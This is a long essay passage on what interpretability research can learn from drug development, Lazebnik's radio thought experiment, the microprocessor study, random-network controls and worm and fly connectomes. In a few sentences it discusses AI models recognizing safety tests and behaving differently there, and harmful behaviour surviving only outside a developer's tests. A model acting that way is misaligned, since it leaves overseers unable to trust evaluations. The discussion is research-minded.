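Thalidomide is a different kind of failure, because its maker had no known mechanism to rely on. *Unlocking a dark past* (Rodríguez-Pérez and Rape, 2018) describes how the German company Grünenthal learned from trying the drug on patients that it made people sleepy. Rats and mice tolerated enormous doses, so the company declared it completely safe, even for pregnant women. Before Grünenthal withdrew it in 1961, it may have caused birth defects in nearly 10,000 children, about half of whom died in childhood. *Comparative Genomics Identifies Putative Interspecies Mechanisms Underlying Crbn-Sall4-Linked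 Thalidomide Embryopathy* reports that mice showed none of the typical malformations at 4,000 milligrams per kilogram, which is 8,000 times a dose that is enough to cause them in humans.

Doctors discovered thalidomide's harm by noticing how many babies had missing or shortened limbs. The explanation came half a century later. In 2010 biologists found that the drug binds to cereblon, part of the machinery that marks proteins for destruction. Donovan, An and colleagues (2018), in *Thalidomide promotes degradation of SALL4*, then showed that the drug makes this machinery destroy SALL4, a protein that limbs need in order to develop. Rodents have a slightly different cereblon, but that alone does not explain why thalidomide doesn't damage their limbs. Mice with a human-like cereblon still had no limb defects when given the drug. Thalidomide led to the destruction of mouse SALL4 only after Donovan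 and colleagues had also made five changes to that protein. Someone who knew only about cereblon would have expected the altered mice to be vulnerable.

Rodríguez-Pérez and Rape conclude that researchers should understand how a drug interacts with its targets before anyone sells it. Understanding thalidomide this way would have helped, but broader testing could have exposed the danger much sooner. Rabbits are sensitive to the drug, so tests on pregnant rabbits could have revealed the malformations in the 1950s. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused to approve thalidomide because she did not have enough evidence that it was safe. The FDA approved it in 1998 for a complication of leprosy, with strict measures to prevent pregnancy, twelve years before anyone identified cereblon as its target.

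### How much does a mechanism improve the odds?

Records of drug development give a better idea than individual stories of how often a known mechanism leads to a good treatment. By the time a company tests a drug on people, it usually has a theory of how the drug works and encouraging results from cells and animals. Even so, only about 10% of programs that reach human trials end in approval, according to *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024). *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales*, a 2026 review, attributes about half of drug failures to lack of effect and about a quarter to safety problems.

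Minikel and colleagues asked whether drugs do better when human genetics supports the theory behind them. Genetic variants act as a kind of natural experiment. If people with an altered version of a gene get a disease unusually often, the gene probably helps to cause it, and a drug that acts on the gene's protein has a better chance of working. The researchers collected 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease, then checked databases for evidence linking the same gene to the same or a very similar disease. They found it for 2,166 pairs, or 7.3%. They compared the two groups by a ratio:

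relative success = P(approval with genetic support) ÷ P(approval without it)

Both probabilities are for drugs that have reached phase I, the first stage of human trials. Their ratio was 2.6, and it rose to 3.7 when the evidence came from a catalog of inherited diseases, where researchers can often be more certain which gene is responsible.

A ratio of 2.6 is large, but most of the supported drugs still fail. Suppose that 10% of all programs succeed and 7% of programs have genetic support. If p is the chance of success without support, then

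0.93 × p + 0.07 × 2.6 × p = 0.10

which gives p ≈ 9%, and about 23% for programs with support. More than three in four of the supported programs would fail.

In most areas of medicine, genetic support helped least in phase I trials, when researchers mainly check a drug's safety and dose in small groups, and most in phases II and III, when they test whether the drug works. We would expect this if knowing the cause of a disease helps more with finding an effective drug than with finding a safe one. The evidence is only suggestive, since safety problems also appear in later phases and companies abandon drugs for other reasons.

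The figure itself calls for caution. In most cases researchers discovered the genetic evidence after the drug program had begun. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* points out that such studies leave it unclear how much companies would gain by using genetic evidence to choose targets in advance. *ct-validation*, a paper from October 2026, adds that the estimate is hard to reproduce because it depends on proprietary data, and offers open software for repeating the analysis.

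Knowing that a gene is linked to a disease is often not enough to produce a treatment. For type 2 diabetes, Minikel and colleagues counted 217 genes that large genetic surveys had linked to the disease before 2020. Excluding genes also supported by evidence from rare inherited forms of diabetes, only one was the target of an approved drug. Of 19 genes behind those inherited forms, four were targets of approved drugs. Most of the databases also didn't record whether a disease came from too much or too little gene activity, which drug designers need to know. Interpretability researchers who have identified millions of features should likewise expect only a few of them to be useful for controlling a model.

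### Finding a treatment and establishing its safety

Imatinib's designers could find a treatment by understanding the protein BCR-ABL and little else. To show from mechanisms alone that the drug was safe, they would have needed to know every other protein it affects, in every organ, and the consequences of each effect. A treatment can work by changing one mechanism, but harm can arise in any part of the body, including parts nobody has studied.

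Trials avoid much of this difficulty because a patient's whole body reacts to the drug, whether or not anyone understands how. But trials also give limited assurance. If none of n patients suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A trial of 3,000 people with no cases of liver failure is therefore compatible with a rate of 1 in 1,000. So regulators keep collecting reports of harm after they approve a drug, when many more people take it.

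Regulators sometimes accept less testing because they understand the mechanism. The closest to a pure example is ICH M7, an international guideline on impurities in medicines. It lets a manufacturer classify a trace impurity as unlikely to cause mutations without a laboratory test, if two different kinds of computer model detect no warning signs in its chemical structure. But these models depend on many earlier tests of other chemicals, and the classification covers only one kind of harm. Regulators also accept new strains in the yearly flu vaccine without a large new trial, relying on long experience with vaccines made in the same way as well as on knowing what the new strain changes.

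Another exception shows how firmly regulators separate safety from effectiveness. When it would be unethical to infect people to test a treatment, as with anthrax, a 2002 FDA rule lets companies demonstrate its effectiveness in animals if scientists understand the mechanism well enough. The rule still requires evidence of safety in humans. Before the agency approved the anthrax antibody raxibacumab in 2012, researchers had tested its safety in 326 healthy volunteers.

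Treatments designed for a single patient go furthest in acting on partial understanding. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a gene-editing therapy designed for his own mutation. They had tested it in mice and monkeys but never in a person, and they began with a low dose. Later that year, FDA officials described a "plausible mechanism pathway" for approving such therapies. Developers who use this pathway must still confirm that the therapy changed its target, show that patients improve, and continue to monitor safety. The doctors in Philadelphia accepted a large uncertainty because the disease was so dangerous, which is different from judging the therapy safe.

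Understanding a mechanism can do more to show that a drug is dangerous than to show that it is safe. Some drugs have caused fatal heart rhythms by blocking hERG, a channel through which potassium leaves heart cells. Companies now check for this early and often drop a candidate that blocks the channel strongly, even if it hasn't harmed anyone. One known route to serious harm can be reason enough to reject a drug, but a candidate that doesn't block hERG may still damage the liver.

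Knowledge of mechanisms also makes tests better. If TeGenero's researchers had known which monkey cells lacked CD28, they would have seen that a monkey tolerating 500 times the human dose was little reassurance. Anthropic's experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5's ability to recognize tests likewise showed that the model's good behavior was weaker evidence of safety than it had seemed.

### What follows for the reply to skeptics

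The history of medicine supports the modest conclusion that interpretability research is worth doing. Imatinib and checkpoint immunotherapy both grew out of research on mechanisms that covered only a small part of the body. But Jenner's success shows that useful results can also come without knowledge of mechanisms. Similarly, AI developers already correct models through further training without knowing which circuits change.

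History also supports the idea that partial understanding can help with safety, in the sense of improving the odds. A good result might look like the one in the genetic studies, where proposals based on a mechanism succeed more often than others but most still fail. Nobody has a comparable figure for interpretability. To get one, researchers would have to record many attempts to fix a model's behavior, including the failures, and compare the attempts guided by the model's internals with the rest. They would also have to check the fixed models for new problems, as the heart trial did by counting deaths as well as extra beats.

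Medicine gives almost no support to the idea that partial understanding can certify a model as safe. Even when regulators accept knowledge of a mechanism in place of some tests, they have results from similar products or limit the judgment to one kind of harm. An AI company could follow their example by combining interpretability with behavioral tests, a limited first release and continued monitoring. But this approach depends on outcomes that people can observe and trust, and a model may recognize a safety test and act differently in it, which a drug cannot do in a clinical trial. Partly because of that possibility, safety researchers are turning to interpretability to make up for unreliable outcomes. Knowledge of mechanisms has rarely been used for that purpose in medicine.

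## Why do some biologists distrust their own methods?

Some biologists doubt that damaging living things, comparing them and recording their activity can explain how a cell or a brain works, though these methods have taught biologists a great deal and helped medicine. Experiments on living things cannot settle the question, because nobody knows the full explanation that the methods are supposed to reach. Two well-known papers therefore test the methods on machines that engineers understand completely, one as a thought experiment and the other in practice. Interpretability researchers have started to run similar checks on neural networks.

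### A catalog of radio parts

Yuri Lazebnik, of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) complains that his field was producing about 10,000 papers a year and becoming more confused. Biologists had published more than 23,000 papers on a single protein, p53, which suppresses tumors, and its role seemed only more mysterious. He suspected a flaw in how biologists approach problems, and remembered a teacher's advice to test a method on a problem with a known solution.

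He chose a broken old Russian transistor radio with about a hundred components, roughly the number of molecules in a fairly complex cell signaling pathway. His imaginary biologists know only that the box should play music. They buy a large supply of working radios, open them and sort the parts by shape and color. Then they remove parts one at a time, or shoot the radios with metal particles and study the ones that malfunction.

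One researcher finds a wire whose removal stops the music. The wire leads to a long extendable rod, which becomes famous as the Most Important Component. Then a student in another laboratory shows that some radios play without the rod but need a graphite object, the Really Important Component. The two camps argue until someone discovers a switch that determines which component the radio needs. An engineer would probably recognize the rod and the graphite object as antennas for different wavebands. The experiments are all sound, but none of the biologists has worked out what an antenna does.

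Eventually the biologists have a catalog of every part, every connection and the effect of removing each part. Lazebnik grants that the catalog sometimes makes a repair possible. If a part is red in working radios but black and smelling of burnt paint in the broken one, replacing it will probably help. The leukemia drug imatinib was a repair of this kind. But a radio may also fail because several of its adjustable parts are slightly out of tune. Those parts look normal and have normal connections, so the catalog doesn't reveal the fault.

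Lazebnik thought biologists lacked a formal language. Engineers draw circuits by fixed rules and label each part with its value, so any engineer can read the diagram, recognize a familiar module such as an amplifier, and calculate what the circuit will do. Biologists tend to draw their favorite protein in the middle with arrows to everything else, and nobody can calculate much from that. Some colleagues objected that cells are too complex for engineering methods. Lazebnik answered that if the biologists' approach works badly on a simple system, it is unlikely to work better on a complex one. Others said biologists knew too little to start calculating. He replied that calculation helps show what is missing. When biochemists' measurements of a reaction didn't match their calculations, they had a reason to look for an undiscovered enzyme.

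This remedy leaves out part of the engineer's advantage. Engineers invented radios, so they knew what an amplifier was before they opened one. Neural networks show that a formal description isn't enough by itself. Developers have the weights of every network they train and the rules for using them, which together describe the network exactly and quantitatively, but they still lack the engineer's stock of familiar modules. Researchers are trying to build up that stock by studying circuits.

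### A microprocessor as a laboratory animal

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, carried out the kind of test that Lazebnik had imagined. They tested the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer and, in almost identical form, the Atari game console of the 1970s. Another team had dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out how all 3,510 transistors were connected. The team had then used this map to build a simulation accurate enough to run the original games.

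Jonas and Kording simulated the chip running ten seconds of *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, with nobody playing, and treated the three games as three behaviors of an animal. They could record every transistor at every moment, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. They also knew what a good explanation would look like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, performs an operation such as adding two numbers, and stores the result. It adds with circuits called adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

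They began with lesions. They forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the first image of each game still appeared:

- With 1,560 of the transistors, none of the games started.
- With 200, two of the three games failed.
- With 186, only one game failed.
- With 1,565, all three games started normally.

(The counts add up to one more than the total the paper gives.) The 186 transistors that affected a single game perform simple operations, such as a step in an addition, which one game happened to need while starting up and the others did not. It would therefore be a mistake to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". The last group is also easy to misread, because a transistor that isn't needed for the first image may be essential a minute later.

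Neuroscientists also look for tuning, meaning that a neuron fires more for some stimuli than for others. Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a neuron firing, and compared the firing rate with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five examples in the paper has a direct role in setting a pixel's brightness. The correlation probably arose because the chip's work and the picture on the screen both change with the stage of the game.

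Other methods also found real structure but didn't lead to an explanation. An algorithm developed for nervous systems sorted the transistors in one region by their connections. Some of these types had recognizable roles, such as holding a value between ticks of the chip's clock, although the chip has only one physical kind of transistor. When Jonas and Kording averaged the activity over small areas, as many brain recordings do, they saw rhythms much like a brain's. On the chip, these rhythms were byproducts of the computation and carried little information about it. In a sample of 64 transistors, most pairs were almost uncorrelated, but a model that treated the transistors as independent failed badly.

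They also used Granger causality, which tests whether the past activity of one region improves predictions of another region's activity. The method correctly indicated that the registers, which hold numbers temporarily, influence the accumulator, which holds results. But it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers during *Pitfall*, and it wrongly indicated communication between two independent parts of the decoder during *Donkey Kong*.

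The most successful analysis summarized the activity of all 3,510 transistors as six patterns. Jonas and Kording compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One pattern closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading memory and writing to it. A neuroscientist would be pleased to find the equivalent in a brain, but knowing that the chip has a clock and uses memory doesn't explain how it adds or what an instruction is.

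The researchers already had all the data, so more would not have helped. They suggest that experiments would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, and that a good theory would have helped most. Someone who knew that processors contain adders, for example, could have looked for one.

### Data and ideas

Biologists outside neuroscience have made similar complaints. In a short 2021 essay for *Nature*, "Biology must generate ideas as well as data", Paul Nurse, who took part in the experiment that rescued yeast cells with a human gene, recalls a warning from Sydney Brenner, who made the worm *C. elegans* a standard laboratory animal: "We are drowning in a sea of data and starving for knowledge." Nurse describes research talks in which speakers present large amounts of data without explaining what hypothesis they are testing or what they conclude.

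Nurse considers careful description, even without a hypothesis, a necessary first step, but says it would have been a pity if Darwin had described the beaks of finches and then stopped thinking. He also repeats Darwin's point that false facts do lasting harm but false theories do little, because other scientists enjoy disproving them. Nurse therefore wants journals and funders to tolerate reasonable ideas that may turn out to be wrong. He agrees with Lazebnik about the value of mathematics, and adds that writing down equations can be useful even if nobody solves them, because it makes the thinking more rigorous.

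Nurse's complaint is milder than the other two. He thinks researchers stop too early, while Jonas and Kording suspect that the standard analyses are misleading. Applied to interpretability, his advice would be to treat a collection of features as raw material for theories, as Flemming's drawings of chromosomes were for later theories of inheritance.

### Is the criticism fair?

Jonas and Kording argue that methods that fail on a microprocessor deserve suspicion, because most of the differences between the chip and a brain should make the chip easier to analyze. They accept much of the objection that the chip is a poor stand-in for a brain. A small team designed the chip over a few years, while evolution produced the brain. Neurons behave partly at random, come in hundreds of types and have far more inputs than a transistor. Brains also contain backups and can reorganize after an injury.

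That argument is convincing for some methods but weaker for lesions. Engineers save space by using the same adder for every program, so researchers can't learn which game it belongs to by damaging it. Jonas and Kording themselves say that parts of a large mammal's brain are much more specialized than parts of the chip. Injuries that harm speech but not comprehension are evidence of this. A trained language model could resemble either the brain or the chip, though the Dallas experiments suggest at least some specialization.

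Another reply is that crude descriptive methods have often led to treatments. In 1990 Hagai Bergman, Thomas Wichmann and Mahlon DeLong reported that destroying a small brain region called the subthalamic nucleus relieved symptoms in monkeys with a drug-induced form of Parkinson's disease. Within a few years surgeons were treating patients by stimulating the same region through implanted electrodes. This is now a standard therapy, though researchers still disagree about why it works. *A dynamical perspective*, a review of methods for measuring gene activity in single cells, compares that field's position to the one Jonas and Kording described, since biologists often lack a satisfying account of how genes control one another. But it also credits the field with great insight into development and disease.

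Jonas and Kording set a standard close to complete reverse engineering, and a method can fall short of it and still be useful. The more serious problem for anyone who relies on partial understanding is that some of it may be false. The methods found the chip's clock, which was an incomplete but true result, but they also pointed to a "Donkey Kong transistor" and to transistors tuned to brightness, and those conclusions would have been false. An engineer who tried to dim the screen by adjusting a transistor that seemed tuned to brightness would probably have broken the game. Partial understanding helps only if the understood part is right, so interpretability researchers need ways to tell true findings from those that are merely plausible.

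### Networks that have learned nothing

A good way to catch false findings is to apply a method where there is nothing to find. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analyzed the scan in a standard way. Some spots in its brain appeared to respond to the photographs. The researchers had tested thousands of spots without correcting for the number of tests. With the usual threshold of 5%, about 500 of every 10,000 tests will give a positive result when no effect exists.

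*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem. Its counterpart to the salmon is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. The paper collects reports that probes, sparse autoencoders and methods for finding circuits have all produced plausible explanations of random networks. It then proposes a test. Researchers apply their method to the trained network and to a number of randomized copies, B, and calculate

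p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) ÷ (B + 1)

If the trained network beats all of 100 random copies, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. Even 20 copies can bring p below 0.05, so the test takes fairly little compute.

One experiment applied this test to BERT, an older language model from Google. Probes used the model's activations for 1,000 film reviews to predict whether each review was positive or negative. They did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained model. But probes on 100 randomized copies of the model also did well, and the trained model's probes were not significantly better at any layer. This can happen because a randomized network still turns each word into its own consistent pattern, so the probe can learn by itself that the pattern for "terrible" goes with negative reviews.

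The same comparison can also support a finding. In another experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small model's activations on their names. A probe on the model's embeddings, the patterns it assigns to words before the first layer, already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. When the researchers kept the embeddings and randomized the later layers, the figure fell to about 38% by the last layer. Probes on the trained model's last layers did clearly better than that. So the model does build up information about geography as it processes a name, but much less than a comparison with guesswork would suggest.

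Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and randomized the weights in several ways. As a further control, they gave a trained model new random noise in place of each word every time it appeared. They trained autoencoders on all of these versions and took 100 features from each.

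A language model then wrote a description of each feature, based on the texts that activated it most. To score the description, the researchers marked words in other texts and asked the language model which had the right words marked. For the larger Pythia models, features from trained and random networks got similar scores, while features from the noise control scored close to chance.

The features themselves differed between the random and trained networks. In random networks they tended to respond to a single word or word fragment, such as "tasks", "small", or the letters "lat" in both "latimes" and "Dovlatov". Such features are easy to describe, so they score well. In the trained network, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, and some of these had good descriptions too. One, for example, responded to phrases about economic development. Heap and colleagues measured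 how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words, and this did distinguish the trained networks from the random ones.

They conclude that a high average score is poor evidence that a sparse autoencoder has found something the model learned, but they do not claim that autoencoders find nothing in trained models. They also mention other researchers' studies in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing models than from random ones, and description scores could distinguish trained single-layer models from random ones.

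### Networks with a known answer

Random networks reveal a method's false discoveries, but to measure what it misses, researchers need a system whose contents they already know. In 2023 a team at DeepMind released Tracr, a compiler that turns a short human-written program into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models. Researchers can then check whether a method recovers the program. Compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones, so a method that succeeds on them may still fail on a real model. The microprocessor drew the same objection. InterpBench, a later collection, addresses this with networks trained to carry out known circuits, which have more realistic weights.

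Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted features instead of programs. They created artificial activations of 100 numbers each by adding together about 20 directions at a time from a list of 3,200. They set each autoencoder to the correct number of features and the correct number active at a time, which nobody knows for a real model. When all the features were equally common, one design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. Three others recovered almost none, though each reproduced about 67% of the variation in the activations. One of these, BatchTopK, closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions.

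An autoencoder can rebuild activations without finding the true features because different combinations of directions can add up to the same activation. Similarly, walking three miles east and then four miles north ends at the same point as walking five miles along the diagonal. With 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, many combinations come close to any given point.

In real language, some concepts are far more common than others. Korznikov and colleagues imitated this by making their most common features active in about 1 of 16 samples and the rarest in about 1 of 300,000. The four designs now reproduced about 71% of the variation. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. This gives some support to Hendrycks and Hiscott's concern about rare cases, since the autoencoders missed the features that would matter most in an unusual situation.

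Autoencoders have done better on easier tests. Heap and colleagues planted 512 features in 256 dimensions, and with the right settings their autoencoders found nearly all of them. That is only two features per dimension, compared with 32 in the harder test. Nobody knows which ratio is closer to that of a real language model, but researchers who study such models commonly train autoencoders with 32 or more features per dimension.

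Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on a real model, Google's Gemma 2 2B. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions. The researchers made deliberately handicapped versions. In one, they fixed the directions at random values. In another, the directions could turn only a limited way from their random starting points. In a third, they fixed the encoder at random values. The summary scores were close to those of normal autoencoders:

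| Test | Handicapped | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Features that people or models can describe | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Matching single features to known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making precise changes to the model's behavior | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These versions could still learn, however. A direction that must keep a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can have a learned part of length 0.6, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. That is a large share in a space of over 2,000 dimensions, where two random directions hardly overlap. Even when the researchers fixed the directions completely, the encoder could still learn when to use them. The comparison with the dead salmon is therefore inexact. But preventing the autoencoders from learning most of what they are supposed to learn hardly changed their test scores, which is good evidence for the paper's main claim that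 current scores cannot establish that an autoencoder's features are the right ones.

Researchers often treat a successful intervention as the strongest evidence for a feature, but the last row of the table shows that the handicapped versions were just as good for making changes. An intervention can show that a pattern affects the model's behavior without showing that the pattern is one of the model's own units. This criticism doesn't weaken the Texas swap much, because the swap didn't depend on features having clear boundaries. A useful control would be to swap in unrelated features at the same strength and check that the answer doesn't become "Sacramento".

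### More than one explanation

Even a method that passes all these tests may produce one explanation when others fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this with a tiny network. Its input X is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either part is 1:

A = X, B = X, output = A or B

A researcher looking for the circuit deletes B by setting it to 0. The output is still always correct, so the researcher concludes that A produces it. A second researcher deletes A and concludes that B does. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't settle the dispute, because the two circuits are the same size. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 rules out the explanation that mentions only B, because the network outputs 1 where that explanation predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the other explanation in the same way, leaving only the circuit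 that contains both parts.

Lazebnik's biologists had a similar dispute about their two antennas, and geneticists ran into the problem with mice that could build muscle without MyoD. In large networks, researchers usually don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish between the candidate explanations. *The Dead Salmons* cites a 2025 study by Méloux and colleagues, who searched very small networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations of the same behavior, some of them for random networks. Many remained even after they kept only those that were accurate and as small as possible.

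Some researchers look for circuits in the opposite order, first proposing an algorithm and then searching for a translation between its steps and the network's activations. If the translation can be complicated enough, this method can also succeed on a random network, because the translation itself performs the computation attributed to the network.

Some defenders of interpretability expect better methods to remove these problems. *The Dead Salmons* replies that many improvements so far, such as limiting how complex a probe can be, are standard statistical precautions that researchers could apply everywhere. Other defenders, including Ayonrinde and Jaburi, propose choosing between explanations by virtues such as simplicity, which helps in many cases but not with A and B. Pragmatists such as Nanda judge an explanation by its usefulness. *The Dead Salmons* is sympathetic to this view but points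 out that a practical test without a random comparison can produce spurious findings too. It also exempts exploratory research from its demands, since such research is meant to suggest hypotheses. That leaves room for the naturalist's approach, provided that someone tests the results later.

Choosing the wrong explanation can leave a harmful behavior in place. Suppose A and B both lead a model to give a harmful answer, and a developer who knows only about A removes A. In the tiny network, the developer would see immediately that nothing had changed. In a large model, B might be active only in certain kinds of conversation. The harmful answers would then disappear from the developer's tests but continue elsewhere.

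## Does full access make a network easier to understand than an organism?

Researchers can copy a network exactly, change any number in it and run it again. They can test an interpretability method on a hundred randomized copies of a network, which no biologist can do with a mouse. Optimists think this access makes networks easier to understand than living things. In its essay *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, contrasts biologists' imperfect measurements with the "perfect access" that AI researchers have. It argues that since biologists have made great progress anyway, interpretability should be the more tractable problem. Amodei encourages neuroscientists to consider the field partly because data is much easier to collect there.

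### Advantages over neuroscience

Olah makes this case in detail in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), starting with recording. A neuroscientist can record only some of an animal's neurons, with limited choice about which ones, and can present only so many stimuli. The recordings are noisy, and synapses, the connections between neurons, weaken temporarily with repeated use. Interpretability researchers often record every neuron in a network on millions of inputs. If they later need something they didn't save, they can run the same input again and get the same activations.

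They also have all the network's connections. Biologists spend years tracing which neurons in a brain connect, and even a finished map, called a connectome, doesn't show whether each connection excites or inhibits the next neuron, or how strongly. *Visualizing Weights*, an article about image networks, compares having a connectome to knowing only which of a network's weights are not zero. In an artificial network, the sign and size of each weight provide the information missing from a connectome.

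Image networks have fewer distinct neurons than a brain does, because engineers apply the same weights at many positions in the picture. Olah estimates that V1, the first area of the human cortex to process vision, has about 150 million neurons. The early layers of the image network InceptionV1 have only about 1,000 distinct neurons, so researchers can study every one. Such a complete study is harder for language models, which have millions of features.

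Neuroscientists also have difficulty working out what a neuron responds to. A neuron that is active for pictures of dogs might detect a whole head, an ear, or something in the background that often appears with dogs. With an artificial network, researchers can start with a picture of random noise and adjust it step by step to make the neuron respond more strongly. If the result shows only an eye, the neuron probably detects eyes. Neuroscientists have tried this with an artificial network standing in for an animal's neurons, but the resulting picture may contain things that affect only the artificial network.

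Experiments on networks are also more precise. Optogenetics lets neuroscientists switch chosen neurons on or off, but interpretability researchers can edit a single weight. In one experiment that Olah cites, researchers removed certain features from a game-playing AI. The AI could no longer detect one kind of enemy but kept its other skills.

Two mice never have the same neurons, and even a laboratory that finds an interesting neuron soon loses it, because electrodes can't stay in place forever and animals die. Olah and researchers at other institutions all study the same network, InceptionV1, so they have thousands of neurons in common, such as 4c:447, which detects cars. Olah is also glad not to have to weigh each experiment against an animal's suffering, though he thinks people should ask whether networks might one day deserve moral consideration.

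Knowledge of the training process is another advantage, though Olah does not list it. Developers know what data they used, can save copies of a network as it learns, and can train it again with one thing changed. Evolutionary biologists mostly have to work from fossils and living species. Richard Lenski's laboratory is an exception. Since 1988, it has frozen samples of its evolving bacteria every 500 generations. When one population evolved the ability to feed on citrate, the researchers thawed its ancestors and let them evolve again. Nobody can do this with mammals over as many generations. Training a leading AI model again is possible, but too expensive to do often.

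Full access makes it much easier to collect data and test ideas, but researchers still have to turn the data into an explanation. Biologists have faced this problem for forty years with the worm *C. elegans*, the first animal whose wiring they mapped.

### What the worm's wiring allowed biologists to predict

*Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (Sar, Patton and colleagues, 2026) reports that the worm's 302 neurons have 6,393 chemical synapses and 890 gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections. The neurons are the same from one worm to the next and connect in largely the same way (*Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*), so a finding about one worm usually applies to others. The same paper notes that the wiring map published in 1986 had a major gap in the nerve cord along the worm's belly.

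The map was useful even before its publication. Martin Chalfie and colleagues used it to work out how a worm backs away from a light touch on the head. They traced paths from the touch-sensitive neurons, then killed individual neurons with a laser to see which ones the response needed. The neuroscientist Cornelia Bargmann said in Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate* that the connectome had helped researchers learn much of what they know about the worm's rapid behaviors. But Emmons writes in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* (2024) that biologists still don't know what many of the worm's neurons do.

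In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues tested how well the wiring predicts the flow of signals. They bred worms in which light could activate one neuron at a time, while a fluorescent protein showed the activity of the others. In 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6%, the second neuron responded to the first reliably enough to meet their strict standard.

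They then simulated the same experiment from the wiring and compared the results. Their measure of agreement was

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the predictions ÷ squared errors from always guessing the average)

Perfect predictions would score 1, and always guessing the average would score 0. The simulation scored below 0, although pairs with strong predicted responses did tend to respond more strongly. Randi and colleagues then adjusted the strength and sign of every connection to fit the measurements as well as possible, without adding new ones. Agreement improved but remained poor.

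One reason is that neurons also release chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid to cells the neurons have no synapses with. The wiring predicted the responses somewhat better in mutant worms with a defect in this kind of signaling. *From the connectome to brain function* (2013) had already warned that biologists would also need to know how individual neurons behave over time and how chemicals change the way circuits work.

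The worm is therefore weaker evidence against interpretability than it first appears. Biologists' map of its neural connections didn't show how strong each connection was or whether it was excitatory or inhibitory, and some signals travelled outside the mapped connections. The developers of an artificial network have its exact weights and know every operation its signals pass through.

More recent models of the worm do better when researchers add measurements of neural activity. The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* reports on two preprints in which the wiring helped to predict neural activity, even though it looks very different from maps of that activity. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, published in December 2025, describes a simulation fitted to data on neurons involved in movement. AI researchers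 don't need to build a simulation, because they can run the network itself. Their problem is closer to the one that Sar and colleagues still call unresolved in the worm, which is how wiring and activity together produce behavior. In Sar and colleagues' simulation, the circuits for crawling mostly formed distinct groups of neurons that respond together, while the circuits for sensing chemicals and touch were spread over several groups.

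### What the fruit fly has added

A connectome of the adult fruit fly brain came nearly forty years after the worm's. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, report that the fly has about 400 times as many neurons and 7,000 times as many synapses as the worm. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* has since mapped the brain together with the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so researchers can trace paths from the brain to the nerves that move the body.

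In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) tried to predict behavior from a very simple simulation of more than 127,000 fruit fly neurons. Each simulated neuron adds up the signals it receives, in proportion to the number of synapses, and fires if the total passes a threshold. The researchers took nearly every parameter from earlier measurements and adjusted only the effect per synapse. When they activated the neurons that taste sugar, the simulation also activated a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. This happened in every run with the real connections, but in only 1 of 100 runs after they shuffled the connection strengths.

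Next they activated 106 types of neuron one by one, in the simulation and in living flies. The simulation predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, and 4 of those did. The predictions were 95% correct, but answering "no" every time would have scored 87%, since only 14 types had any effect. Finding 10 of those 14 with one false alarm is more impressive. Shiu and colleagues suspect that one neuron type the simulation handled badly relies on chemical signals they had left out.

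Researchers have also drawn new ideas from the wiring. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) predicted from connections alone that certain cells in the fly's visual system detect the orientation of edges. Kyllmann and Keesey report that later recordings supported this. They also describe two types of neuron wired as a toggle switch, a pattern found in gene networks too. Each type receives signals from one of two visual pathways and inhibits the other pathway. Because neurons involved in aggression connect to this switch, researchers predicted that an aggressive state would act through it, and experiments confirmed this.

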